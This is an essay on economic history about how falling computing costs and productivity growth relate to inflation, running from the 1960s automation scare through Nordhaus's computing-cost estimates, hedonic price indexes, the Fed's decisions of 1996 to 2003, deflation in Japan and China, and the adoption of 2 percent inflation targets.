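In 1961 the American unemployment rate was 6.7 percent, and many people blamed machines. Car makers had linked their machine tools so that engine blocks moved from one cutting operation to the next without anyone touching them, and offices were buying computers to do the work of clerks. President John F. Kennedy said in February 1962 that the country's main domestic challenge in the 1960s would be to maintain full employment while automation replaced workers.

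In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They forecast that computers joined to self-regulating machines would soon be able to produce almost without limit and need less and less human labor. Like Howard Scott's Technocracy group in 1932, they expected that many people would be left without the wages to buy what the machines made, and they asked the government to guarantee everyone an income. In 1965 the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do, but he did not expect mass unemployment.

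Congress set up a commission on automation, which reported in 1966. It concluded that unemployment had been high because demand had grown too slowly. If output per hour rises 3 percent a year and the labor force grows 1.5 percent, the economy has to produce and sell about 4.5 percent more each year to keep unemployment from rising. Growth fell short of that in the late 1950s. Output grew nearly 6 percent a year between 1961 and 1966, helped by a large tax cut, and unemployment fell to 3.8 percent. Factories employed over three million more people in 1969 than in 1961.

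The scare was mostly about jobs and incomes, but it implied that output would grow faster than spending. Instead, spending grew faster. The Vietnam War added to demand, and by 1969 consumer prices were rising 5.5 percent a year. Machines that could do all human work did not arrive within Simon's twenty years, so the decade did not test the memorandum's claim about an economy that hardly needs workers.

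### What a calculation cost

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated the cost of calculation from the 1850s to 2006, using data on 253 devices. His unit of computer power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. For each device, he calculated the cost of ownership, assuming a real interest rate of 10 percent, depreciation of 10 percent a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. He then added running costs, divided the total by the device's computer power and corrected for inflation.

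Nordhaus chained several tests together because no single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer. He used the speed of addition for the earliest machines, formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory for the first computers, and test suites of real programs for recent ones. Errors can build up in such a chain, so a colleague checked the result by having a Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person with a pencil in this direct test, compared with 410 billion times by the chained index.

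Progress in computing was slow before the Second World War. Even in 1946, at a contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan needed 120. Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell less than 1 percent a year until about 1945 and then began to fall very rapidly. The table converts his logarithmic yearly rates to ordinary percentages.

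| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing, after inflation | Yearly rise in consumer prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 36% | 4.1% |
| 1955–65 | 35% | 1.6% |
| 1965–75 | 30% | 5.5% |
| 1975–85 | 19% | 7.2% |
| 1985–95 | 52% | 3.5% |

At these rates, computing that cost $1 million in 1950 cost about 1.5 cents in 1995, although the dollar lost more than 80 percent of its value over that period. By comparison, Nordhaus notes that the price of electricity fell about 6 percent a year relative to wages in the half-century after its introduction.

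Computers were too small a part of the economy to explain why inflation was highest in the decade when computing costs fell most slowly. If they had made up 1 percent of spending, a yearly fall in computing costs of 52 percent instead of 19 percent would have lowered inflation by about a third of a percentage point. Inflation actually fell by 3.7 points between the decades with those two rates.

Nordhaus measured the price of calculation, which fell faster than the price of a computer. A Dell computer that cost $809 in late 2005 contained a processor worth $218. The other $591 paid for the disk drive, case, software and other parts, whose prices had fallen much more slowly. According to Nordhaus, an official index for personal computers fell about 25 percent a year relative to other prices between 1990 and 2004, while the cost of computer power fell about 44 percent a year between 1990 and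 2002. The slower figure is more relevant to the price level, which depends on the prices of the products people buy.

### Counting a better computer as a cheaper one

Even the slower figure is adjusted for quality, so it differs from the change in the price on the label. If a shop sells a computer for $1,500 this month and a better one for $1,500 next month, a quality-adjusted price index falls, because the buyer gets more for the same money.

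The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* explains how. In June 1999 the bureau's economists collected the prices and features of 685 desktop computers and used a regression to estimate how much each feature added to the price. Another megabyte of memory added $1.686, and another megahertz of processor speed added $3.533. Suppose a manufacturer raises the memory of its $1,500 model from 32 to 64 megabytes and leaves the price alone. The additional memory is worth 32 × $1.686 = $53.95, so the index records a price change of

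(1,500 − 53.95 − 1,500) ÷ 1,500 = −3.6 percent

If the manufacturer also raises the processor speed from 400 to 450 megahertz, that adds $176.65 of value, and the same $1,500 counts as a 15.4 percent price cut.

Economists call this a hedonic price index. Following identical models from month to month would require no regression, but computer models leave the market too quickly for that. Only 8 percent of the personal computer models in one study's 1989 sample were still on sale unchanged in 1990.

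American statisticians were late to measure changes in computer prices. *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP* (Landefeld and Grimm, 2000) reports that the national accounts assumed constant computer prices until December 1985. According to *Changing the item structure of the Consumer Price Index* (Lane, 1996), the consumer price index had no separate component for information processing until 1987.

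Better quality accounts for most of the measured fall in computer prices. Between 1995 and 1999 the average price that buyers paid fell 8.7 percent a year for desktops and 4.6 percent for laptops, while the official quality-adjusted index for personal computers fell 33.3 percent a year. Sceptics suspected that the regressions used to adjust for quality exaggerated the fall. In response, Landefeld and Grimm cite a study that tracked the prices of identical models every quarter, often enough to catch the price cuts when a new processor appeared. It found that desktop prices fell 30.6 percent a year between 1994 and 1998, compared with 31.0 percent in a hedonic (regression-based) index built from the same data.

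That agreement suggests the statistics were sound, but it does not mean every buyer gained as much. Someone who only wrote letters had little use for a faster processor, and could not buy the old machine new at a third of its former price. Quality adjustment also doesn't change how much people spend on computers. In the quantity equation, it splits the same spending into a lower P and a higher Y.

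### The dispute over chip prices

The official index of microprocessor prices fell 48 percent a year between 2000 and 2004 but only 6 percent a year between 2009 and 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017) that the slowdown was mostly measurement error. Their own index fell 42 percent a year in both periods.

The official index tracked the prices of identical chips over time. In 2000 and 2001 Intel, the main producer, cut the listed price of every new desktop chip within a year, so following old chips showed how quickly prices were falling. By 2010 it was cutting the prices of only about a fifth of them that soon. If a chip sells for $300 two years in a row, and in the second year Intel introduces one that is twice as fast for the same price, the index stays flat even though $300 now buys twice the speed.

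Byrne and colleagues therefore compared new chips with older ones, measuring quality by each chip's score on a standard set of programs. They gave most weight to a chip's first year on the market, because Intel may have been giving large customers unlisted discounts on older chips.

In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Kenneth Flamm found that quality-adjusted prices did fall more slowly, for memory chips and custom-made chips as well as for Intel's processors. Flamm measures quality by a chip's features, such as its clock speed, number of cores and memory, because the programs people run keep changing and a single benchmark may give some of them the wrong weight. When Byrne and colleagues tried an index based on features, it fell only 14 percent a year after 2009. They rejected that result because it would mean that chips hardly improved after 2004. Clock speeds stalled then because faster chips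 overheated, but Intel kept raising performance in other ways, such as putting several cores on one chip.

A rough calculation from Byrne and colleagues' figures supports them on the main point. The average listed price of new chips fell 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, and performance rose 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. Together, these rates make a given level of performance 31 percent cheaper each year (0.89 ÷ 1.29 = 0.69). Their own estimate is steeper partly because fast chips sell at a premium. In most years after 2006, a chip with 10 percent more performance sold for about 28 percent more, so their regressions treat each gain in speed as a large gain in value. Flamm is probably right that progress slowed, since performance had risen 60 percent a year in the 1990s, but it remained far faster than 6 percent.

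The dispute matters little for the price level, because most chips go into other products and are not counted separately in GDP. Byrne and colleagues estimate that adopting their index would barely change real GDP growth.

### What cheap computers took off inflation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Relative importance of components in the Consumer Price Indexes* lists spending shares for December 2000. Personal computers and related equipment made up 0.079 percent of the index, televisions 0.157 percent and audio equipment 0.139 percent. With other video and information equipment, consumer electronics came to about 0.46 percent. By the earlier formula (share times price change), a 25 percent fall in computer prices over a year would have lowered inflation by 0.02 percentage points. The same fall across all these electronics would have lowered it by about 0.12 points.

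The figure for computers was too low because of how the bureau updates its weights. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Relative Importance and Weight Information for the Consumer Price Indexes* explains that, between surveys of household spending, the bureau multiplies each weight by the change in the item's price. When computers get cheaper, their weight shrinks, even if people are buying many more of them. The bureau used to update the spending surveys behind the weights only every 10 to 15 years, but in 2002 it began updating them every two years. By December 2007 the weight of computers was 0.242 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How BLS Measures Price Change for Personal Computers and Peripheral Equipment*. Even at that weight, a 25 percent fall in computer prices would lower inflation by only 0.06 percentage points.

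Businesses bought most computers, so computers weighed more in the GDP price index than in consumer price indexes. In 1998, after the boom in computer investment had begun, GDP inflation was 1.3 percent, and Landefeld and Grimm calculate that computers had lowered it by 0.4 percentage points. Computer prices were falling about 24 percent a year, so this implies that computers made up about 1.7 percent of GDP.

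Cheaper computers lowered inflation less before 1995 than they did later. The price of computers that businesses bought fell more than 17 percent a year between 1975 and 1996, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. If computers made up 1 percent of GDP, a high estimate for most of those years, they lowered inflation by about 0.17 percentage points a year while consumer prices rose about 5 percent a year. Even so, the price of business equipment as a whole rose more than 2 percent a year.

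### Why the share need not grow

When a good gets cheaper, its share of spending falls unless people buy enough more of it. Televisions fell from about 0.5 percent of American consumer spending in 1966 to 0.1 percent in 2015, according to Nextgov's *From Phonographs to iPhones* (2016). In 1994 people spent a smaller share on televisions, video equipment and sound equipment together than they had spent on televisions alone three decades earlier. Nextgov warns that the statistics changed over time, so the comparison is approximate. A household that already has a television gains less from a second one, and people have limited time to watch.

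Computers were different, because firms kept finding new uses for them. Nordhaus estimates that Americans had about one unit of computer power for each hour of work around 1950 and about a trillion units in 2005. But computers, software and office equipment rose only from 0.1 percent of the country's capital in 1945 to 2.3 percent in 2000. The cost of computing halved about 36 times over those years, so each halving raised the share by roughly 9 percent. The figure is rough because the category includes software and office machines, whose prices fell more slowly. This small rise suggests that the amount of computing grew only slightly faster than its price fell. Nordhaus explains that each further calculation is worth less, because people do the most valuable ones, such as the payroll, first.

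### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the American economist William Baumol described what happens when some industries improve quickly and others hardly at all. His best-known example is a string quartet, which needs as many musicians and as much time to play a piece as it did when the piece was written. Musicians' pay still has to rise, or they would leave for better-paid work in industries with growing productivity. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, which economists call the cost disease.

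Suppose 100 people work in an economy that produces only gadgets and home care visits. Each worker can make one gadget or one visit a day, and all earn the same wage. People always want gadgets and visits in equal numbers. Then gadget workers become four times as productive as at the start, and later sixteen times, while care workers' productivity does not change.

| | Start | Gadget productivity × 4 | Gadget productivity × 16 |
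|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making gadgets | 50 | 20 | 6 |
| Workers making care visits | 50 | 80 | 94 |
| Gadgets per day, and visits per day | 50 each | 80 each | 94 each |
| Growth in output since the previous column | | 60% | 18% |
| Gadgets' share of spending | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Price of a visit, in gadgets | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Both steps multiply gadget productivity by four, but the second adds much less to output because few gadget workers are left to move into care. Output can never exceed 100 gadgets and 100 visits, even if machines make gadgets without any workers. This result depends on what people want. If they always spent half their income on gadgets, they would buy 200 gadgets and 50 visits after the first step, the share of spending that goes to gadgets would not shrink, and the second step would raise output as much as the first.

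The table does not say what happens to the price level, since that depends on total spending. Suppose a gadget and a visit each cost $100 at the start, so that people spend $10,000 a day. After the first step:

- If people still spend $10,000 a day, wages stay the same, a visit still costs $100 and a gadget costs $25. The two together cost $125 instead of $200, so the price level has fallen 37.5 percent.
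- If spending rises 60 percent, in line with output, wages also rise 60 percent. A visit costs $160 and a gadget $40, and the price level is where it started.
- If spending rises 140 percent, a visit costs $240, a gadget costs $60, and the price level has risen 50 percent.

In all three cases, a visit costs four times as much as a gadget. The cost disease explains why care becomes more expensive relative to gadgets, but it cannot cause inflation by itself.

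American prices between 1950 and 1995 looked most like the third case. Consumer prices rose about sixfold, and medical care prices almost fifteenfold. College tuition more than tripled between 1980 and 1995, while consumer prices less than doubled. Health care spending grew from about 5 percent of GDP in 1960 to about 13 percent in 1995. In the December 2000 price index, medical care and education together made up 8.6 percent, more than a hundred times the weight of computers. At those weights, a 0.25 percent rise in medical care and education prices was enough to offset a 25 percent fall in computer prices.

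The cost disease only partly explains the rising cost of health care and education. Richer and older people want more care, and insurance pays much of the bill. Measurement also exaggerates the contrast with computers. Landefeld and Grimm say that for about 20 percent of GDP, including education and some financial services, statisticians still estimated output from costs or inputs, which builds in the assumption that productivity hardly grows. A better treatment may then look like a more expensive one, whereas statisticians adjust the price of a better computer for quality. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) found that much of the productivity growth of their time came from the industries that made computers and chips, while services that used computers heavily, such as finance, continued to lag. The same weak measurement may explain part of that lag.

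### Spending that outgrew output

Computers' small share of the economy limited how much they could add to total output, but it does not explain why prices rose. Between 1950 and 1995, American output grew about 3.5 percent a year and total spending about 7.5 percent, so the price level rose almost 4 percent a year. If spending had grown 2 percent a year with the same output, prices would have fallen 1.4 percent a year, about as fast as in the United States between 1880 and 1896, and the price level would have roughly halved by 1995. Such slow spending growth would probably have reduced output as well. An economy can therefore have inflation alongside a remarkable technology, or deflation without one.

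The Federal Reserve had reasons to let spending grow so fast, though it could have chosen otherwise. In 1946, after the Depression, Congress made high employment a goal of government policy, and in the 1960s many economists believed that slightly higher inflation would reduce unemployment. When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, the Federal Reserve let spending grow even faster rather than accept a deeper recession.

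The Federal Reserve reversed course in late 1979 under a new chairman, Paul Volcker, and short-term interest rates rose to nearly 20 percent. Consumer inflation fell from 13.5 percent in 1980 to 3.2 percent in 1983, and unemployment went above 10 percent. This happened during the decade when, by Nordhaus's estimates, the cost of computing fell more slowly than at any other time since the war.

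## The internet boom and the fear of deflation, 1995 to 2013

American productivity growth picked up around 1995 after two slow decades. Output per hour in private business outside farming grew 1.4 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and then about 3 percent a year until 2004. Firms were buying computers in large numbers and connecting them, first within their own offices and then over the internet.

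| Percent per year | 1990–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour outside farming (approximate) | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Real output | 2.6 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Money supply (approximate) | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Total spending | 5.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Consumer prices | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Productivity growth doubled after 1995, but consumer inflation fell by only 0.6 percentage points, because spending also grew faster. If spending had kept growing 5.1 percent a year while output grew 4.3 percent, the price of all output would have risen about 0.8 percent a year instead of the actual 1.7 percent.

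### What computers contributed

Economists split the growth of output per hour into three parts: more equipment per worker, better-skilled workers, and more output from the same inputs. They estimate the contribution of equipment by multiplying its share of national income by the growth rate of equipment per hour worked. If income from computers is 5 percent of national income and the stock of computers per hour worked grows 20 percent a year, computers add 0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point to annual productivity growth.

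Using this method, Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, compared the early 1990s with the years after 1995 and credited computers with roughly two-thirds of the improvement. Productivity growth rose by about one percentage point. Firms' greater use of computers, software and communications equipment accounted for nearly half a point of that, and faster progress in making computers and chips for about a quarter of a point. The Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson treated the fall in computer prices as the key to the surge in *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. As chipmakers became more efficient, equipment got cheaper and firms in every industry bought more of it.

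Robert Gordon, another leading productivity researcher, objected at first that nearly 90 percent of the economy had seen no speed-up. Later data went against him: productivity kept growing through the recession of 2001, when it would normally have slowed. By 2002 the gains were coming more from service industries and less from new equipment. The accounting method explains those later gains poorly because it measures the contribution of computers only by the return that firms earn on them. If a retailer buys computers in 1998 and reorganizes its warehouses around them in 2002, the gain from reorganizing counts as more output from the same inputs.

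Forecasters took years to accept that productivity was growing faster, and the Federal Reserve had to set interest rates in the meantime. In early 1996 the president's economic advisers expected productivity to grow 1.2 percent a year until 2002. Private forecasters in a regular survey did not raise their long-run estimate from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent until 2000 (Anderson and Kliesen 2011, *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*).

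### The decision of September 1996

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Federal Reserve's main interest rate, met on September 24, 1996, with the rate at 5.25 percent. Unemployment had fallen to 5.1 percent, and the Fed's staff thought inflation would start to rise if unemployment stayed below 5.5 to 6 percent. Hourly earnings were growing 3.4 percent a year, the fastest since 1990. The yield on 30-year government bonds had risen from 6 to about 7 percent since January, a sign that investors expected more inflation. A week before the meeting, Reuters had reported a leak that eight of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents wanted a higher rate. *In Holding Steady on Interest Rates, Fed Takes a Big Chance*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted economists who wanted a small rise to 5.5 percent as a "preemptive strike".

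The argument for raising the rate depended on the productivity figures. If wages rise 4 percent a year and output per hour rises 1 percent, labor cost per unit rises about 3 percent, and firms will eventually pass that on to customers. If output per hour is really rising 2.5 percent, labor cost per unit rises only about 1.5 percent.

Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, believed that the official productivity figures were too low. Executives had been telling him since 1992 that new software was changing how they ran their factories. In December 1995 he told the committee that the computer revolution did not show up in the productivity statistics mainly because "the data are lousy". He also pointed out that profits were growing quickly, when they should shrink if wages rise, prices hardly do and productivity is flat.

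Greenspan asked the Fed's economists to look at productivity sector by sector, and they presented their results at the September meeting. Slifman and Corrado (1996), in *Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs*, reported official figures showing that since 1973 output per hour had grown about 1.25 percent a year in private business as a whole and 1.75 percent in nonfinancial corporations, which made up about two-thirds of the total. Those corporations therefore accounted for about 1.2 points of the 1.25, and the rest of private business had contributed almost nothing to productivity growth for more than twenty years. At unincorporated businesses, many of them small service firms, measured output per hour had been falling 0.5 percent a year since 1980. Yet their owners' share of income had held up, although firms that become less efficient every year should go bankrupt.

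Slifman and Corrado thought bad price data was the most likely explanation. Statisticians calculate the real output of, say, law firms by dividing their revenue by a price index. If the index rises too fast, real output appears to stagnate. The two economists recalculated the total, assuming that productivity in 17 service industries had stayed flat instead of falling. Growth in output per hour came out nearly half a percentage point a year higher, and inflation lower by the same amount.

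This was good evidence that the statistics were wrong, but it gave little support for leaving the interest rate alone. If the data had understated productivity growth by half a point for twenty years, the error also affected the past figures the staff had used to estimate how far unemployment could safely fall. Greenspan's case required a recent speedup in productivity growth, which Slifman and Corrado had not found. For evidence of a speedup, he relied on what executives told him, on profits, and on his belief that workers were too worried about losing their jobs to machines to demand large raises.

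According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996), most members thought inflation was more likely to rise than to fall, but that any increase would probably be small and gradual. They considered the outlook uncertain enough to wait. The committee voted 11 to 1 to hold the rate at 5.25 percent, though a few members called the decision close. It agreed to raise the rate promptly if the risk of inflation grew. Gary Stern, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, dissented because tight labor markets had eventually led to higher inflation in the past.

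Inflation excluding food and energy fell gradually through 1996 and 1997, while unemployment fell to 4.7 percent. The first estimates for the third quarter of 1996, published after the meeting, showed year-over-year productivity growth slowing to 0.4 percent, from 3.4 percent a year earlier. The revised figures show it rising from 1.6 to 2.5 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026).

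Greenspan was right about productivity, but other things also kept inflation low. The dollar rose, imports got cheaper, oil prices fell in 1998 and employers' spending on health insurance grew slowly. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, credits Greenspan's method of looking for contradictions in detailed data, and also lists deregulation, global trade and stable food and energy prices among the causes of the boom. Greenspan's doubts prevented a rate rise, but the Fed's policy was not loose in these years. It raised the rate to 5.5 percent in March 1997 and did not cut it as inflation fell, so the real interest rate was around 3 percent that year.

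### Why the Fed raised rates in 1999 and 2000

By 1999 almost everyone on the committee accepted that productivity was growing faster. In 1998 pay per hour at nonfinancial corporations had risen 4.0 percent and output per hour 3.8 percent, so labor cost per unit had risen only 0.2 percent. The Fed nevertheless raised its rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, from 4.75 to 6.5 percent.

The staff gave two reasons why fast productivity growth would not keep inflation down for long. One was that wages catch up. Suppose wages are rising 4 percent a year when productivity growth jumps from 1.5 to 3 percent. Growth in unit labor costs then drops from about 2.5 to 1 percent. Once workers and employers expect the faster productivity growth, wages rise 5.5 percent a year and unit labor costs again rise 2.5 percent. In a 1998 staff simulation that raised productivity growth by one percentage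 point for a decade, the effect on unit labor costs wore off within a year.

The other reason was that higher productivity growth can raise demand before it raises supply. Firms that expect better returns order equipment at once, but the equipment adds to output only over several years. Share prices jump on the prospect of higher profits, and shareholders spend some of the gain. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) reports that in February 2000 Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor, cited staff forecasts in which an extra 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth added half a point to demand growth. The real interest rate then has to rise to keep demand in line with supply.

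A standard textbook model of growth makes the same point in a simple equation:

r = ρ + θ × g

In the equation r = ρ + θg, r is the real interest rate that balances saving and investment in the long run, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and θ is how strongly they prefer an even standard of living over time. People who expect to be much richer in ten years want to borrow against that income today, and a higher interest rate discourages them. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, a rise in g from 1.5 to 2.5 percent raises r from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain because estimates of θ vary widely.

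If the central bank lets inflation fall by the same one point, it can leave its rate unchanged. In 1999 the Fed wanted to keep inflation about where it was, so it had to raise its rate.

Committee members saw little inflation. Before the half-point rate rise of May 2000, Greenspan told them that companies' unit costs had fallen over the previous six months. Consumer prices rose 3.4 percent in 2000, mostly because of oil, and inflation excluding food and energy was 2.4 percent. Greenspan's main worry was the stock market. He wanted higher rates to reduce the effect of share prices on spending, but feared that a large increase might "crack" the market. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000 and had lost 78 percent of its value by October 2002. Companies cut their orders for equipment, and a recession began in March 2001.

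Investment fell so sharply that some of the earlier demand must have rested on hopes that failed, which supports the case for raising rates. But the crash began before the last and largest increase, and inflation might have stayed low without that increase. Fed officials are still debating the issue. Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, warned in May 2026 that people who expect higher productivity may spend more today (Kitco, 2026), while Kevin Warsh, about to become chairman, stressed that productivity lowers inflation. John Williams of the New York Fed offered a way to reconcile the two views, arguing that people revise their expectations slowly and so at first treat a lasting speed-up in productivity as temporary (Kitco, *Fed's Williams*, 2026). That matches the order of events in the 1990s, when inflation eased in the first years and the Fed worried about excess demand later.

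### Japan and "good deflation"

Japanese companies had access to the same computers, but Japan's price level fell. Share and land prices had collapsed in the early 1990s, and firms spent the rest of the decade paying off debts while banks hid bad loans. In November 1997 a large regional bank and one of the four biggest securities firms failed. Consumer prices began to fall in 1999 and were about 3 percent lower by 2005. The Bank of Japan cut its overnight rate to almost zero in February 1999 and soon promised to keep it there until worries about deflation had passed.

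Some officials at the bank doubted that the falling prices were a problem. Masaru Hayami, its governor, argued that many prices were falling because of new technology, cheap imports from China and more efficient shops, not weak demand. In his view, these price cuts raised real incomes and gave the bank no reason to keep its emergency interest rate of zero, which also deprived savers of income and kept weak firms alive. The argument looked plausible in 2000, when profits were recovering and output grew almost 3 percent.

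On August 11, 2000, the bank's policy board voted 7 to 2 to raise the rate to 0.25 percent, after rejecting a government request to postpone the decision. One of the two dissenters was Kazuo Ueda, who became governor in 2023. With prices falling about 0.7 percent a year, the real interest rate was about 1 percent. Within months the worldwide technology slump reached Japan's exporters. The bank cut the rate again in February 2001, and in March it eased policy further than any central bank had since the Second World War.

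Hayami's account, like the one David Wells gave in 1889, explains only relative prices. If productivity had caused the deflation, Japanese output would have grown quickly and money wages would have held steady, as they did in Britain after 1880. Instead, output grew 0.7 percent a year between 1998 and 2012, and total spending fell 0.5 percent a year. Average money wages dropped by more than a tenth between 1997 and 2012, partly because firms replaced full-time staff with part-timers. Unemployment rose from 3.4 percent in 1997 to 5.4 percent in 2002. Japan's deflation was demand-driven but mild. Real output per hour kept growing, a shrinking working-age population caused some of the slowdown in total output, and prices never fell fast enough to set off the spiral that Fisher described.

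### The first quantitative easing

In March 2001 the Bank of Japan stopped targeting an interest rate and began targeting the quantity of bank reserves, a policy that became known as quantitative easing. It first aimed to raise reserves from about 4 trillion yen to 5 trillion, and by early 2004 its target was 30 to 35 trillion. It bought more government bonds to create the reserves, and promised to continue until consumer prices, excluding fresh food, had stopped falling in a lasting way.

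The monetary base grew by roughly 70 percent in about four years, but the money supply grew only about 2 percent a year. Banks had more reserves than they needed and were still reducing their loans, because few sound firms wanted to borrow. The policy probably helped to calm the banking system, and the promise to continue it kept longer-term interest rates low. The central bank ended the policy in March 2006, when prices seemed to have stopped falling, but prices fell again from 2009.

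### China's falling prices

China also had falling consumer prices in 1998, 1999 and 2002, with output growing faster than in almost any other country.

| Percent per year, approximate | Japan 1998–2012 | China 1997–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Real output | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Money supply | 2 | 15 |
| Total spending | −0.5 | 8.8 |
| Price of all output | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| Consumer prices | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Average money wage (towns only for China) | −1 | 14 |

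Consumer prices fell at about the same pace in both countries, but a Chinese worker in a formal city job earned nearly twice as much in 2002 as in 1997, which made any debt easier to repay.

Rising supply explains part of China's deflation. Factories were becoming much more productive, harvests were good and the government was cutting tariffs before it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. But demand was also weak. State firms laid off more than 20 million workers, the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 hurt exports, and many factories had built more capacity than they could use. Farmers received much less for their grain, so rural incomes rose slowly. China also kept the yuan fixed at about 8.28 to the dollar while neighboring currencies fell, which put downward pressure on Chinese prices, much as a gold standard would have.

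The output figures may also be too high. Thomas Rawski, an American economist who studies China, pointed out that official growth was 7.8 percent in 1998 while energy use fell, and suggested that the economy had hardly grown that year. If he was right, the deflation of 1998 was mostly demand-driven. Growth after 2000 is less in doubt. Even if the official figures are correct, output growth of more than 8 percent a year lowered consumer prices by only 2 percent in five years. The money supply doubled in that time, and prices would have risen steeply if people had not held much more of their income as money.

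### The Fed's deflation concern of 2003

After the internet boom ended, the Fed went from worrying that demand would be too strong to worrying that it would be too weak. In 2000 its staff had feared that fast productivity growth would push demand ahead of supply. By late 2001 they feared that slower productivity growth would make demand fall before supply did, and in March 2002, when productivity was growing faster again, the committee discussed whether the faster growth might cause deflation. Anderson and Kliesen note the irony of this reversal. The worry changed because demand had weakened. Firms had already bought their computers and were now producing more with fewer workers, so employment kept falling until the summer of 2003, well after the recession had ended. Inflation excluding food and energy fell from 2.7 percent in late 2001 to about 1 percent two years later.

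Bernanke's speech of November 2002, the one with the alchemist, was partly a response to this risk. To prevent deflation, he wanted the Fed to keep inflation above zero, protect the banking system and cut interest rates early and sharply if inflation was already low and the economy weakened. If the rate did reach zero, he suggested several ways to go on:

- The Fed could promise to keep its rate at zero for a set period, which would lower longer-term rates too.
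- It could announce a ceiling on the yields of government bonds, for example those due within two years, and buy as many as necessary to enforce it. The Fed had held down bond yields in this way between 1942 and 1951.
- It could lend to banks for fixed terms at little or no interest and accept company bonds and other private assets as security.
- It could buy mortgage bonds backed by government agencies, or foreign government bonds to lower the dollar, though he left the dollar to the Treasury.
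- Congress could cut taxes while the Fed bought the bonds that paid for the cut, so that the government would in effect hand out new money.

The Fed followed the advice to act early. In May 2003 it said that an unwelcome fall in inflation was more likely than a rise, and in June it cut its rate to 1 percent, the lowest since the 1950s. In August it promised to keep rates low for "a considerable period". A year after the cut, it began raising the rate a quarter of a point at a time.

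House prices rose by more than half between 2001 and 2006 and then collapsed. In 2007 John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, blamed the low rates for much of the boom. His argument used a formula that he had devised for judging interest rates:

rate = inflation + 2 + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × (output gap)

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. If it was minus 2 percent in 2003, the formula gives an interest rate of about 3.5 percent using consumer price inflation of 2.3 percent. The Fed's preferred inflation measure leaves out food and energy, and statisticians first put it at around 1 percent. Using that figure, the formula gives 1.5 percent, close to the Fed's actual rate. Statisticians later revised the figure up by about half a point, so the danger of deflation had been smaller than officials thought.

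Bernanke, by then chairman, replied in 2010 that lax mortgage lending mattered more than interest rates. House prices had also boomed in countries with higher rates, such as Britain. He makes a convincing case that the Fed's rate alone cannot explain the size of the bubble, but low rates probably added to it.

George Selgin and David Beckworth, who have both argued that some earlier deflations were benign, made a different criticism with Berrak Bahadir in 2015. They argued that the Fed had mistaken the effects of a productivity boom for a shortage of demand, and had pushed its rate below inflation while productivity growth was raising the real interest rate the economy needed. Their criticism fits 2004 better than early 2003. Total spending grew only 3.3 percent in 2002 but 6.6 percent in 2004, when the Fed's rate never went above 2.25 percent.

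### Why targets settled near 2 percent

Central banks began to announce inflation targets in the 1990s. New Zealand aimed for 0 to 2 percent from 1990, Canada for 2 percent by 1995, and the European Central Bank for less than 2 percent from 1999. The Fed's committee debated what rate to aim for in July 1996. Greenspan thought inflation should be zero, if measured properly. Janet Yellen, then a Fed governor, preferred 2 percent, and most of the committee agreed with her for the time being.

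One reason was the difficulty of measuring inflation. A commission of economists reported in December 1996 that the American consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, largely because it was slow to account for new and improved products. If so, measured inflation of zero would mean that the cost of living was falling by about 1 percent a year.

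Yellen's main argument was about wages. Employers rarely cut pay, even when a trade is in decline. If typists' pay needs to fall 1.5 percent relative to prices and inflation is 2 percent, employers can do this with a raise of 0.5 percent. If inflation is zero, they must cut pay or dismiss people.

Japan's experience added the strongest reason to aim for inflation above zero, which was to leave room to cut interest rates. The Fed lowered its rate by 5.25 points between 1990 and 1992, by 5.5 points between 2001 and 2003, and by about 5 points in 2007 and 2008. If the normal real rate is 2 percent, a central bank with zero inflation has only 2 points to cut, and an ordinary recession would use that up. Williams and a fellow Fed economist, David Reifschneider, estimated in 2000 that the rate would be stuck at zero about 5 percent of the time with a 2 percent inflation target and about 14 percent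 of the time with a zero target.

The European Central Bank clarified in May 2003 that it wanted inflation close to 2 percent, and Britain adopted a 2 percent target that December. The Fed announced one in January 2012 and the Bank of Japan a year later. Few wanted a much higher target, because at higher rates people begin to notice inflation and build it into their plans.

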